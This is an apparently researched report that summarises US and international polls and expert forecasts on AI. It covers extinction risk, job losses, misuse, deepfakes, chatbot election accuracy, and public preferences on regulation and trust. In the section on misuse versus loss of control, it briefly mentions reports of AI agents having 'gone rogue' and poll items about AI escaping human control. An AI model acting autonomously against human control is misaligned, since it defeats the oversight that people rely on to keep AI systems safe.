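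Careful forecasters also consider extinction from AI unlikely but give it high priority. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute. When asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avert threats to humanity, they gave AI the largest share.

In June 2023, 87% of adults gave extinction by AI some chance above zero. A month earlier, Reuters/Ipsos had found that only 61% agreed AI could threaten civilisation, although that is a broader risk than extinction. The samples differ, but many people seem to agree that AI "could" threaten humanity only if they think the chance is more than negligible.

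The June survey found that 59% of adults agreed, and 26% disagreed, that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities examined the reasons people gave for disagreeing. The most common was that other problems mattered more. Only 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction, and some of those thought it dangerous in other ways. Another 8.8% said humans would keep AI under control. If the same proportions hold across the population, about 6% of American adults disagree with the statement because they don't think AI would cause extinction.

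### Are experts less worried than the public?

| Group | Outcome and form of answer | Median |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, June 2023 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100, percentage | 15% |
| College graduates, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100, percentage | 2% |
| The same sample of graduates | Extinction caused by AI by 2100, odds | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100, percentage | 0.38% |
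| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100, percentage | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or disempowerment as severe and permanent, percentage | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |

AI experts appear less worried than the public in Rethink Priorities' sample, but slightly more worried than the graduates who represented the public in the tournament. The graduates differ from American adults in education and partly in nationality, and they answered before most people had used a chatbot. It is unclear how much each of these differences contributes to the gap between the graduates' 2% and the Rethink Priorities sample's 15%.

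The tournament is the best source on the experts' views, because participants spent months on their answers and the institute paid them for accuracy and persuasiveness. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median forecast was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither group much closer to the other.

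Some of the disagreement probably comes from who took part. The 3% figure is based on the answers of 29 AI specialists. Of all the experts in the tournament, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts were not randomly selected from their fields, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to spend a summer discussing it.

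Later events have not settled who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and superforecasters and experts did equally well. Both beat educated members of the public, and both underestimated AI progress. This matters for the low estimates of risk, because participants thought extinction more likely if AI advanced quickly. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and experts from 2% to 6%, on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the economy as deeply, would arrive by 2070. People who had expected slow progress would presumably give higher estimates today.

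AI Impacts ran the much larger survey of AI researchers. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Each answered one of three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version set no time limit, another allowed a hundred years, and the third asked about humans failing to control advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. The answers were as skewed as the public's, with *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) giving a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the version with no time limit.

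Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because many of the questions took the perspective of people who expect doom, and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the organisers had left out the conferences on AI and ethics. Others pointed out that some of the funding came from effective altruists.

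The FAQ responds to the concern that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good defence of the sample, but it doesn't address van Erven's complaint, and AI Impacts concedes that some respondents had in mind outcomes short of extinction. The researchers' 5% therefore covers more outcomes than the public's 15%, so the gap between American adults and researchers is larger than it looks.

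AI Impacts also considered whether the researchers' 5% might shrink as the graduates' did. It argues that a person whose real guess is one in a million, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. It also says it knows of only one study that found the effect. But in that study people did move from several percent to one in millions, so the rounding argument is weaker than it sounds. The better defence is that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, whereas people with a shaky grasp of probability should give lower numbers as they reflect. The question will stay open until someone asks researchers for odds. AI Impacts surveyed them again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the FAQ.

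How respondents are recruited can affect their estimates more than expertise does. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times the researchers'. The organisers attributed much of the difference to who chooses to attend such an event.

The most recent comparison covers AI's effects in general, not extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions in repeated waves. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. The groups differed most on how AI would affect people's own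 abilities, with 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public expecting it to make people better at solving problems. About two-thirds of both experts and the public expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The public is more pessimistic even though the panel's answers suggest that it expects AI to be less powerful. On a scale of technological importance where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 that of a century, experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups were probably too cautious. They expected AI to handle tasks of three to three and a half hours at that reliability by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three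 hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

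## What do people fear from AI at work and from its misuse?

Many Americans who agree that AI could threaten humanity think it unlikely to do so, but most Americans expect it to cause job losses. Four pollsters have asked more than once whether AI will leave the country with fewer jobs, more jobs or about the same number.

| Pollster | Period in the question | Expected fewer jobs, earlier | Expected fewer jobs, latest | Expected more jobs, latest |
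|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) | 5% |
| Gallup | Next 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | not given |
| Quinnipiac | None | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | 7% |
| CBS News | None | 62% (February 2026) | 65% (May 2026) | 18% |

The rises at Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac are too large to be due to chance, but the three-point rise at CBS could be. Gallup had recorded 75% before 2025, so worry about jobs was also slightly low in 2025, and Quinnipiac's increase may include some rebound from that. Even so, people seem to have changed their minds. Between Quinnipiac's two surveys, the share expecting more jobs fell from 13% to 7% and the share expecting little difference fell from 24% to 18%. The share with no opinion barely moved, unlike the same share on Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life.

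Pew's figure is probably lower than Gallup's because Pew includes people who are not sure in its total. They made up 14% of the sample in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among those who gave a view, 83% expected fewer jobs. In the CBS poll, 18% said AI would increase the number of jobs, about three times the share at Pew or Quinnipiac. CBS reported no "not sure" answers, so undecided people may have had to choose an answer. The order of the options may also have mattered, since CBS named "increase" first and Quinnipiac named "decrease" first.

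In an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults by the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience, respondents expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to add jobs (Berkowitz, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, 2026). In a University of Pennsylvania survey, only 19% expected AI to be good for "the economy" (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). These results may not conflict, because "the economy" can include wages and jobs as well as growth. Someone who expects AI to speed up growth, but expects the gains to go to shareholders, could still doubt that it will be good for the economy.

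Many people also think the job losses are deliberate. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said AI companies were encouraging the use of AI because they wanted to replace human workers, and 68% said the companies wanted to make tasks easier. At least 46% therefore believed both.

Fewer people mention jobs when nobody lists the possible harms for them. For *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, the American polling firm Change Research asked respondents to write how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. Job loss and economic displacement were by far the most common theme, but only about one in five of those who answered raised it.

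### Workers and their own jobs

People worry less about AI's effect on their own jobs than on jobs overall. In a February survey of 2,425 adults by CBS News (2026), 62% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, while 47% of those with a job expected fewer jobs in their own field within about ten years. Annenberg found in February and March that 41% of employed people were very or somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In March, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Annenberg's figure is probably higher because its question also covered lost hours.

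In the Quinnipiac poll, more than 70% of both white-collar and blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities. So at least four in ten workers expected this but were not concerned about their own jobs. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that people find it easier to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out.

That may be true, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine in ten of the workers who expected to keep theirs. Compared with one in ten, 30% is high, but a worker who sees a 5% chance of losing her job to AI could reasonably call herself somewhat concerned.

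Workers are also growing more concerned about their own jobs. The share of employed people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned has risen nine points from 21% in April 2025, more than chance would explain in samples of about 800 workers. Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Gallup's workplace survey of February 2026 also found growing alarm that new technology would replace people's jobs, even as more employees used AI frequently. Still, 80% of workers in the February CBS poll felt very or somewhat secure that they could stay in their job as long as they wanted.

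Workers are divided over whether AI will make work easier. In that CBS poll, 35% expected AI to make jobs in their field easier to do, 32% expected harder, and 33% expected no impact. The three-point lead for "easier" is too small to distinguish from chance, but in September CBS News again found more workers expecting AI to make jobs easier than harder.

A poll commissioned by the Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal advocacy group, had a much bleaker headline result. Ipsos surveyed workers on its probability panel from 11 to 16 June 2026. Two-thirds expected AI to make workers' experience worse by eliminating jobs and increasing the pressure on those who remain, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). One-third expected an improvement, according to Semafor's *AI exacerbates ‘class divide,’ progressive poll shows*, and better-paid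 workers were more hopeful.

The hopeful share is about a third in both polls. CBS offered workers a neutral answer, which a third of them chose, while the Groundwork shares add up to almost 100% without one. The questions also measure different things, because an easier job can be less secure. For example, an accountant whose software now does the routine half of the work has an easier job but more reason to fear losing it.

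In a May 2026 poll by CNBC and SurveyMonkey, more than half of workers said AI would eventually do at least some parts of their job as well as they could, and a quarter thought it could replace at least 25% of their responsibilities (SurveyMonkey, 2026). A quarter had considered changing industries. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 80% of adults said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program supervised them directly and assigned their tasks and schedule.

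### How many jobs, and what to do about it

Polls usually ask whether AI will increase or reduce the number of jobs, and hardly ever by how much. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for numerical estimates in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the extinction tournament, ran the study with university economists and a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, paid for it.

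Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected usable forecasts from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers and 38 superforecasters. They also surveyed 401 members of the public recruited through an online platform. The survey took eight hours on average and included background information and historical data. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they invited finished it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for experience and region barely changed the results.

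Participants first judged how far AI would advance by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14% and the public gave it 18%. Both estimates may be too low, since the institute's other panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve in 2026.

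Participants then forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. They made one forecast based on their overall expectations and another assuming rapid progress, and did the same for economic growth.

| Group (median forecast) | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050, rapid AI progress | Yearly growth, late 2040s | Yearly growth, rapid AI progress |
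|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 60.0% | 54.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Labor force participation is likely to fall even without AI, because the population is ageing. To estimate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The economists expected participation to fall from its February 2026 level of 62% by 2.8 points after slow progress and by seven points after rapid progress. The 4.2-point difference amounts to about 11 million of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which the researchers rounded down to 10 million lost jobs. Job losses after rapid progress could be higher, since people who are out of work but still looking count as participants.

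The public forecast smaller losses than the economists did. Its median forecast for 2030 was 62.0%, the same as the rate in February 2026. In the latest ordinary polls, between 65 and 79% of Americans expect fewer jobs. These results are compatible, because a person who thinks AI will eliminate one job in two hundred can truthfully answer "fewer jobs". The setting probably mattered too, since people who had just studied decades of slow-moving employment figures may have given milder answers than they would have given a telephone pollster. They were also volunteers willing to complete a very long survey, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what the whole country expects.

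The public was more pessimistic than economists about where people would find work after rapid AI progress. Economists expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force in 2025 to 57% in 2050, while the public expected them to shrink to 42%.

Economists and the public also preferred different remedies. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37% supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), and 14% supported a job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it. According to Karger and colleagues, the public supported both targeted programmes like retraining and the two broader policies, the job guarantee and the basic income.

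The public expected milder job losses than the economists and still wanted more done, so different forecasts can't explain this difference. The public's doubts about care and service jobs may be part of the reason, since retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for. Economists may also have given more weight to the cost of the larger schemes and to evidence that targeted help works. One study that Karger and colleagues cite found that an American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade shortened their unemployment by more than three months and raised their total earnings by over $18,000. A simpler possibility is that the public approved of anything that sounded helpful because it did not have to choose between the policies.

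The split doesn't follow political lines neatly either. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collaborative dismissed a basic income when he presented the group's poll, but said a public stake in AI companies could be part of a solution.

### Privacy, fakes and elections

When a pollster asks about other harms as well as job losses, jobs no longer come first. Annenberg surveyed 1,320 adults on a probability panel in June and July 2026 about AI's effect on six areas of life over the next ten years. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) found that 69% expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on employment and 51% on the accuracy of news and information online. Privacy is clearly ahead, but the three-point gap between children's safety and jobs is too small to mean much. Of these six areas and seven others Annenberg had asked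 about in the spring, medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57% to 16%.

Fake recordings are one way AI could make online information less accurate. In March 2026, 56% of adults told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat confident that they could tell an authentic video or recording from an AI-generated fake, and 42% were not. Quinnipiac did not test their ability to do so. In the same poll, 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. The share who have passed on a fake must be higher, because some of them never found out.

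Few Americans want AI-generated images or audio in political advertisements to go unregulated. When Quinnipiac asked how the federal government should handle them, 45% favored requiring disclosure, 38% favored banning them all, and 11% favored no regulation.

Chatbots could mislead voters without anyone intending it. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, and 8% said they were using chatbots to find election information (*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Of that group, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, and 40% were looking up practical matters such as registration or polling places.

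NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on tests of seven chatbots by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. In October, 13.9% of the answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Anthropic's chatbot Claude was wrong or out of date on a third of the voting questions. Anthropic objected that Claude may have lacked some of its safeguards because the researchers had partly used a connection meant for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with answers from Claude's website and found similar results.

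Pew's figures suggest the danger was still limited in 2026. If 40% of the 8% each asked a chatbot one practical question, that is about 3% of adults. At the nonprofit's error rate, roughly one adult in 500 would have received an answer that could mislead them. That could matter in a very close race, and the number will grow if more people rely on chatbots.

Governments can misuse AI too, and public opinion of military AI depends on its purpose. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 51% of adults opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36% supported it. Adults were almost evenly divided on the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against.

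### Misuse against loss of control

People rate many concerns highly when they rate each one separately. In an autumn 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Respondents could give both goals the top rating, so the results do not show which they would put first.

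When Quinnipiac asked people in September 2026 to choose between the two dangers, 52% chose misuse by humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. Only 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. CBS News asked about each danger separately that month and also found more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own.

The 33% figure for agents was probably raised by timing, because the Quinnipiac University Poll asked the question shortly after public warnings that AI agents had gone rogue. But the wording favoured misuse, because "used by humans to do harm" can cover a swindler who clones a voice, a government that builds AI weapons and perhaps an employer who replaces a whole department, whereas an autonomous agent is one kind of threat. Quinnipiac did not offer job losses as a separate answer, so the poll cannot show whether people fear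 them more than either danger.

People who chose misuse as the greater worry could still fear loss of control. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, so at least 40% of adults must have had that concern without choosing autonomous agents as the greater worry.

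## What rules for AI do people want, and whom do they trust to make them?

Most Americans want rules for AI, even if the rules slow its development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google head Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Asked to choose between two priorities for the government, 80% of adults wanted it to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

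In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the lead and the rules. The wording may have increased support for the rules a little, because "maintain" suggests keeping something that already exists, and the country had no general federal law on AI safety.

Later polls with different wording gave similar results. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In May, 80% of registered voters said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation and 19% chose innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*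 (2026) found that in June and July 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% too much.

### Specific measures and their costs

Support stays high when pollsters ask about specific measures. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports on a self-funded survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026. In it, 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review before release. Eighty percent would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. The questions mentioned no drawbacks. Support and opposition for the first two measures add up to 100%, so people without a view had to pick a side or skip the question.

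The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people on a proposal and shows them the best arguments on each side, which experts from both camps have checked, before asking for their verdict. In the summer of 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels. The main proposal in its report, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was a test that AI programs would have to pass before anyone could use them for decisions such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an independent body would run the test, and a program that failed "would not be approved for general use". This is close to a licence, and the questionnaire compared it to the approval of new drugs.

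Respondents rated five arguments for the test and five against. Every argument against it convinced a majority:

| Argument against testing | Found it convincing |
|---|---|
| It gives federal bureaucrats too much power over AI | 69% |
| Industry can test its own products faster | 64% |
| The law already makes companies liable for harm | 62% |
| Caution raises costs for consumers and hurts innovation | 60% |
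| The market will solve the problem | 59% |

The arguments in favour convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents, and in the end 79% favoured the test and 20% opposed it. People evidently found arguments on both sides convincing, since at least 43% accepted both the argument that government should prevent harm before it happens and the reply that such caution is expensive and hinders innovation. Some of the support was lukewarm. Only 70% rated the proposal above "just tolerable" on a scale from 0 to 10, so at least nine of the 79 percentage points came from people who rated it "just tolerable" or lower.

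The survey presented liability as an alternative to testing. Most people agreed that courts could hold companies responsible after the event, and most of those who agreed must still have wanted testing. That suggests they don't regard liability as enough, but it doesn't show what liability rules they would want.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports support for the other measures: 78% for audits of AI programs already in use, 80% for labels on all publicly shared deepfakes, and 74% for requiring companies to tell the government on request how they trained their decision-making AI. The program put similar proposals to 2,509 adults in February 2026, and its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports 86% support for labels, 74% for audits, and 80% for a new federal agency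 to monitor AI and enforce the rules.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The wording of the first question favored the group's position, because it described the standards as stopping AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative put all the responsibility on users. Two fairer questions had smaller margins. Respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. Across the eight wordings on federal oversight that the group tried, support ranged from 59% to 78%.

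Majority support holds up when a question states a trade-off, but the trade-offs in these questions are vague. Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast may not see slower development as a loss, and none of these polls named a sum of money. Support can fall sharply when a poll does name one. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% at $50. Support for safety tests starts much higher and people want them for a different reason, so it might fall less, but no pollster has tested that with a price.

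### What people choose when proposals differ in several ways

Most of these questions cover one measure at a time. A real law combines several features, and someone may like its purpose but not the body in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested such combinations with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of randomly selected features. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from its online panels, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries: Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

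Each proposal for regulating AI had three features, with two possible values each:

- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it;
- it would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents saw two proposals side by side, picked the one they preferred, and rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They did this three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a short text on AI's benefits and risks in that field. Altogether they judged 256,302 proposals.

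Random drawing isolates the effect of one feature. Suppose safety proposals win more often than innovation proposals. This can't be because governments develop more of the safety proposals, since the computer assigned governments and firms to both kinds equally often. The same is true of the level, and of any feature a respondent might read into the text. These influences balance out over thousands of pairs, so the remaining difference in how often the two kinds win is the effect of the purpose.

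Respondents chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. This does not mean that 56% of people put safety first. The computer never showed two identical proposals, but in three pairs out of seven both had the same purpose, and there a safety proposal could only win against another safety proposal. Those pairs pull the figure towards 50%. If *p* is the chance that safety wins when it actually faces innovation, then

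(4/7) × *p* + (3/7) × 0.5 = 0.563

which gives *p* = 0.61. In a direct contest, then, the safety proposal won about three times in five.

That is a clear preference but a much milder one than ordinary polls suggest. The same arithmetic for the American respondents gives about 65%, whereas nine in ten of the Americans who chose a side in Gallup's poll chose the rules. One reason is that the experiment offered two kinds of regulation, not a choice between rules and speed. It also had no "unsure" option, so people without a view had to choose, which pulled the result towards an even split. Some of them picked the proposal they saw first. Respondents chose the first-listed proposal 55.8% of the time, 11.6 points more often than the second, a gap nearly as large as the effect of safety. Because safety proposals came first as often as second, this did not distort the comparison, but it does show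 that people held many of their choices lightly. About 39% failed a test of whether they were reading the questions, and leaving them out made the preferences slightly stronger.

The other two features mattered far less. Proposals from governments won 2.9 percentage points more often than proposals from technology firms, and international rules won 2.9 points more often than national ones. In direct contests, each preferred option would win about 52 or 53% of the time. The preference for government also changed as respondents moved from one field to the next. Compared with the first field, it was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third, which implies that it was only about half a point in the first.

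| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

*Gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means that respondents preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from chance.*

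Lundgren and Tallberg report that people in all seven countries put safety first, but their weighted estimates for China and India fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Indian estimate is especially rough because the sample included few people with little schooling, and the weighting counts some of them as 17 respondents each. Chinese respondents cared most about who makes the rules. They strongly preferred that government make them and that they be national rather than international. Americans had no preference between national and international rules.

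The researchers suggest that people in China and India want the growth AI may bring, that Brazilians and South Africans look to companies because their states are weaker, and that the two leading AI powers see less need for partners. These are reasonable guesses, but seven countries are too few to test them.

Preferences also depended on where AI was used. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI at work, but they preferred governments for policing (by 4.6 points) and warfare (by 3.4 points). International rules had their biggest lead in warfare, at 5.0 points.

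People chose the most popular combination, safety-focused rules made by governments at international level, about 59% of the time. They chose the least popular, innovation-focused rules made by technology firms at national level, about 41% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the first to the European Union's AI Act and the second to the current American approach. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the neutral midpoint of 4, so people were choosing between options they mostly accepted. The experiment cannot show whether people would accept costs to get the rules they prefer.

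### Trust in companies, parties, government and experts

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026, 45% said they had no trust at all in them, 29% not so much, 21% some and 3% a lot. Trust in business in general is hardly higher, with 27% telling Gallup (2026) that they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

The lowest figures for trust in companies come from a 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters commissioned by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group that opposes Big Tech's influence. Only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025). Many people are suspicious even when the companies ask for regulation. In Verasight's June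 poll, 43% said the industry's proposed rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public, and a third didn't know enough to say.

Neither political party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the autumn AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest split between Democrats and Republicans, the Los Angeles Times reported. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle the issue. Results were similar in a March NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which 20% thought Republicans were better at handling AI, 19% Democrats, 33% neither, and 24% saw no difference, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). In the autumn poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

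Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI is low and stable. Draeger reports that 39% of voters in 2023 and 36% in January 2026 were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. In polls of about a thousand people, that difference could be due to chance. In the January poll, 63% lacked that confidence, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. In May, two-thirds of adults doubted that government policy would ensure that people used AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

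Independent experts appear to be the most trusted, although the evidence is indirect. When Gallup asked in 2025 who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company, and respondents could choose more than one. People who want experts to run the tests may not trust them on AI generally. On who should write the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together on shared rules, and only 16% would let each company write its own.

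### Regulation by a government that people doubt

Most Americans want AI regulation, and most doubt that their government can do it well. People may hold both views partly because they expect companies to regulate themselves even worse. When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% said the government, 16% said the companies, and 35% were not sure.

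People may also have low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI because they think it isn't trying. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, most voters said that Trump and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously. Someone who thinks so has good reason to tell Fox News that the government can't regulate AI properly and to tell Annenberg that it has done too little. If people doubted the government mainly because they disliked its interference, many more than 8% should have said it had done too much.

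The Maryland survey gives the most direct evidence, because respondents heard the case against government before they decided. At least 48% accepted that federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and could build their own bias into the tests, but still favoured the tests. But the proposal allowed an independent body to run them, which probably made it easier to accept. The standards Quinnipiac asked about were also "independent".

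Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not predict whether people in the seven countries they studied wanted AI regulated. But respondents who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for government over firms as the regulator. Wanting rules and trusting a rule-maker thus seem to be largely separate opinions, which is why people can agree almost unanimously that they want rules while being split on whom they trust to make them.

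How divided the public looks on who should make AI rules depends on the options a poll offers. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first even though few people trust it, but the three government options together drew 61%, almost exactly the share that preferred government-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center offered only two choices in early 2026, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure (*AI Topline*, 2026).

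Support for a particular regulator may also depend on who holds office. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. That question concerned information rather than regulation, though, and support for Maryland's test before release changed little, from 81% in 2024 to 79% in 2025 and 78% in 2026. In 2026, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans supported the test.

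## Do people want AI development slowed, paused or banned?

People can support safety tests for AI without wanting its development slowed. Pollsters ask about speed separately, and headline writers often merge four positions on it. The first is that AI is moving too fast, which doesn't imply any particular remedy. The second is that developers should slow down. The third is that they should pause work on more powerful AI until some condition is met. The fourth and most drastic is that nobody should ever build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

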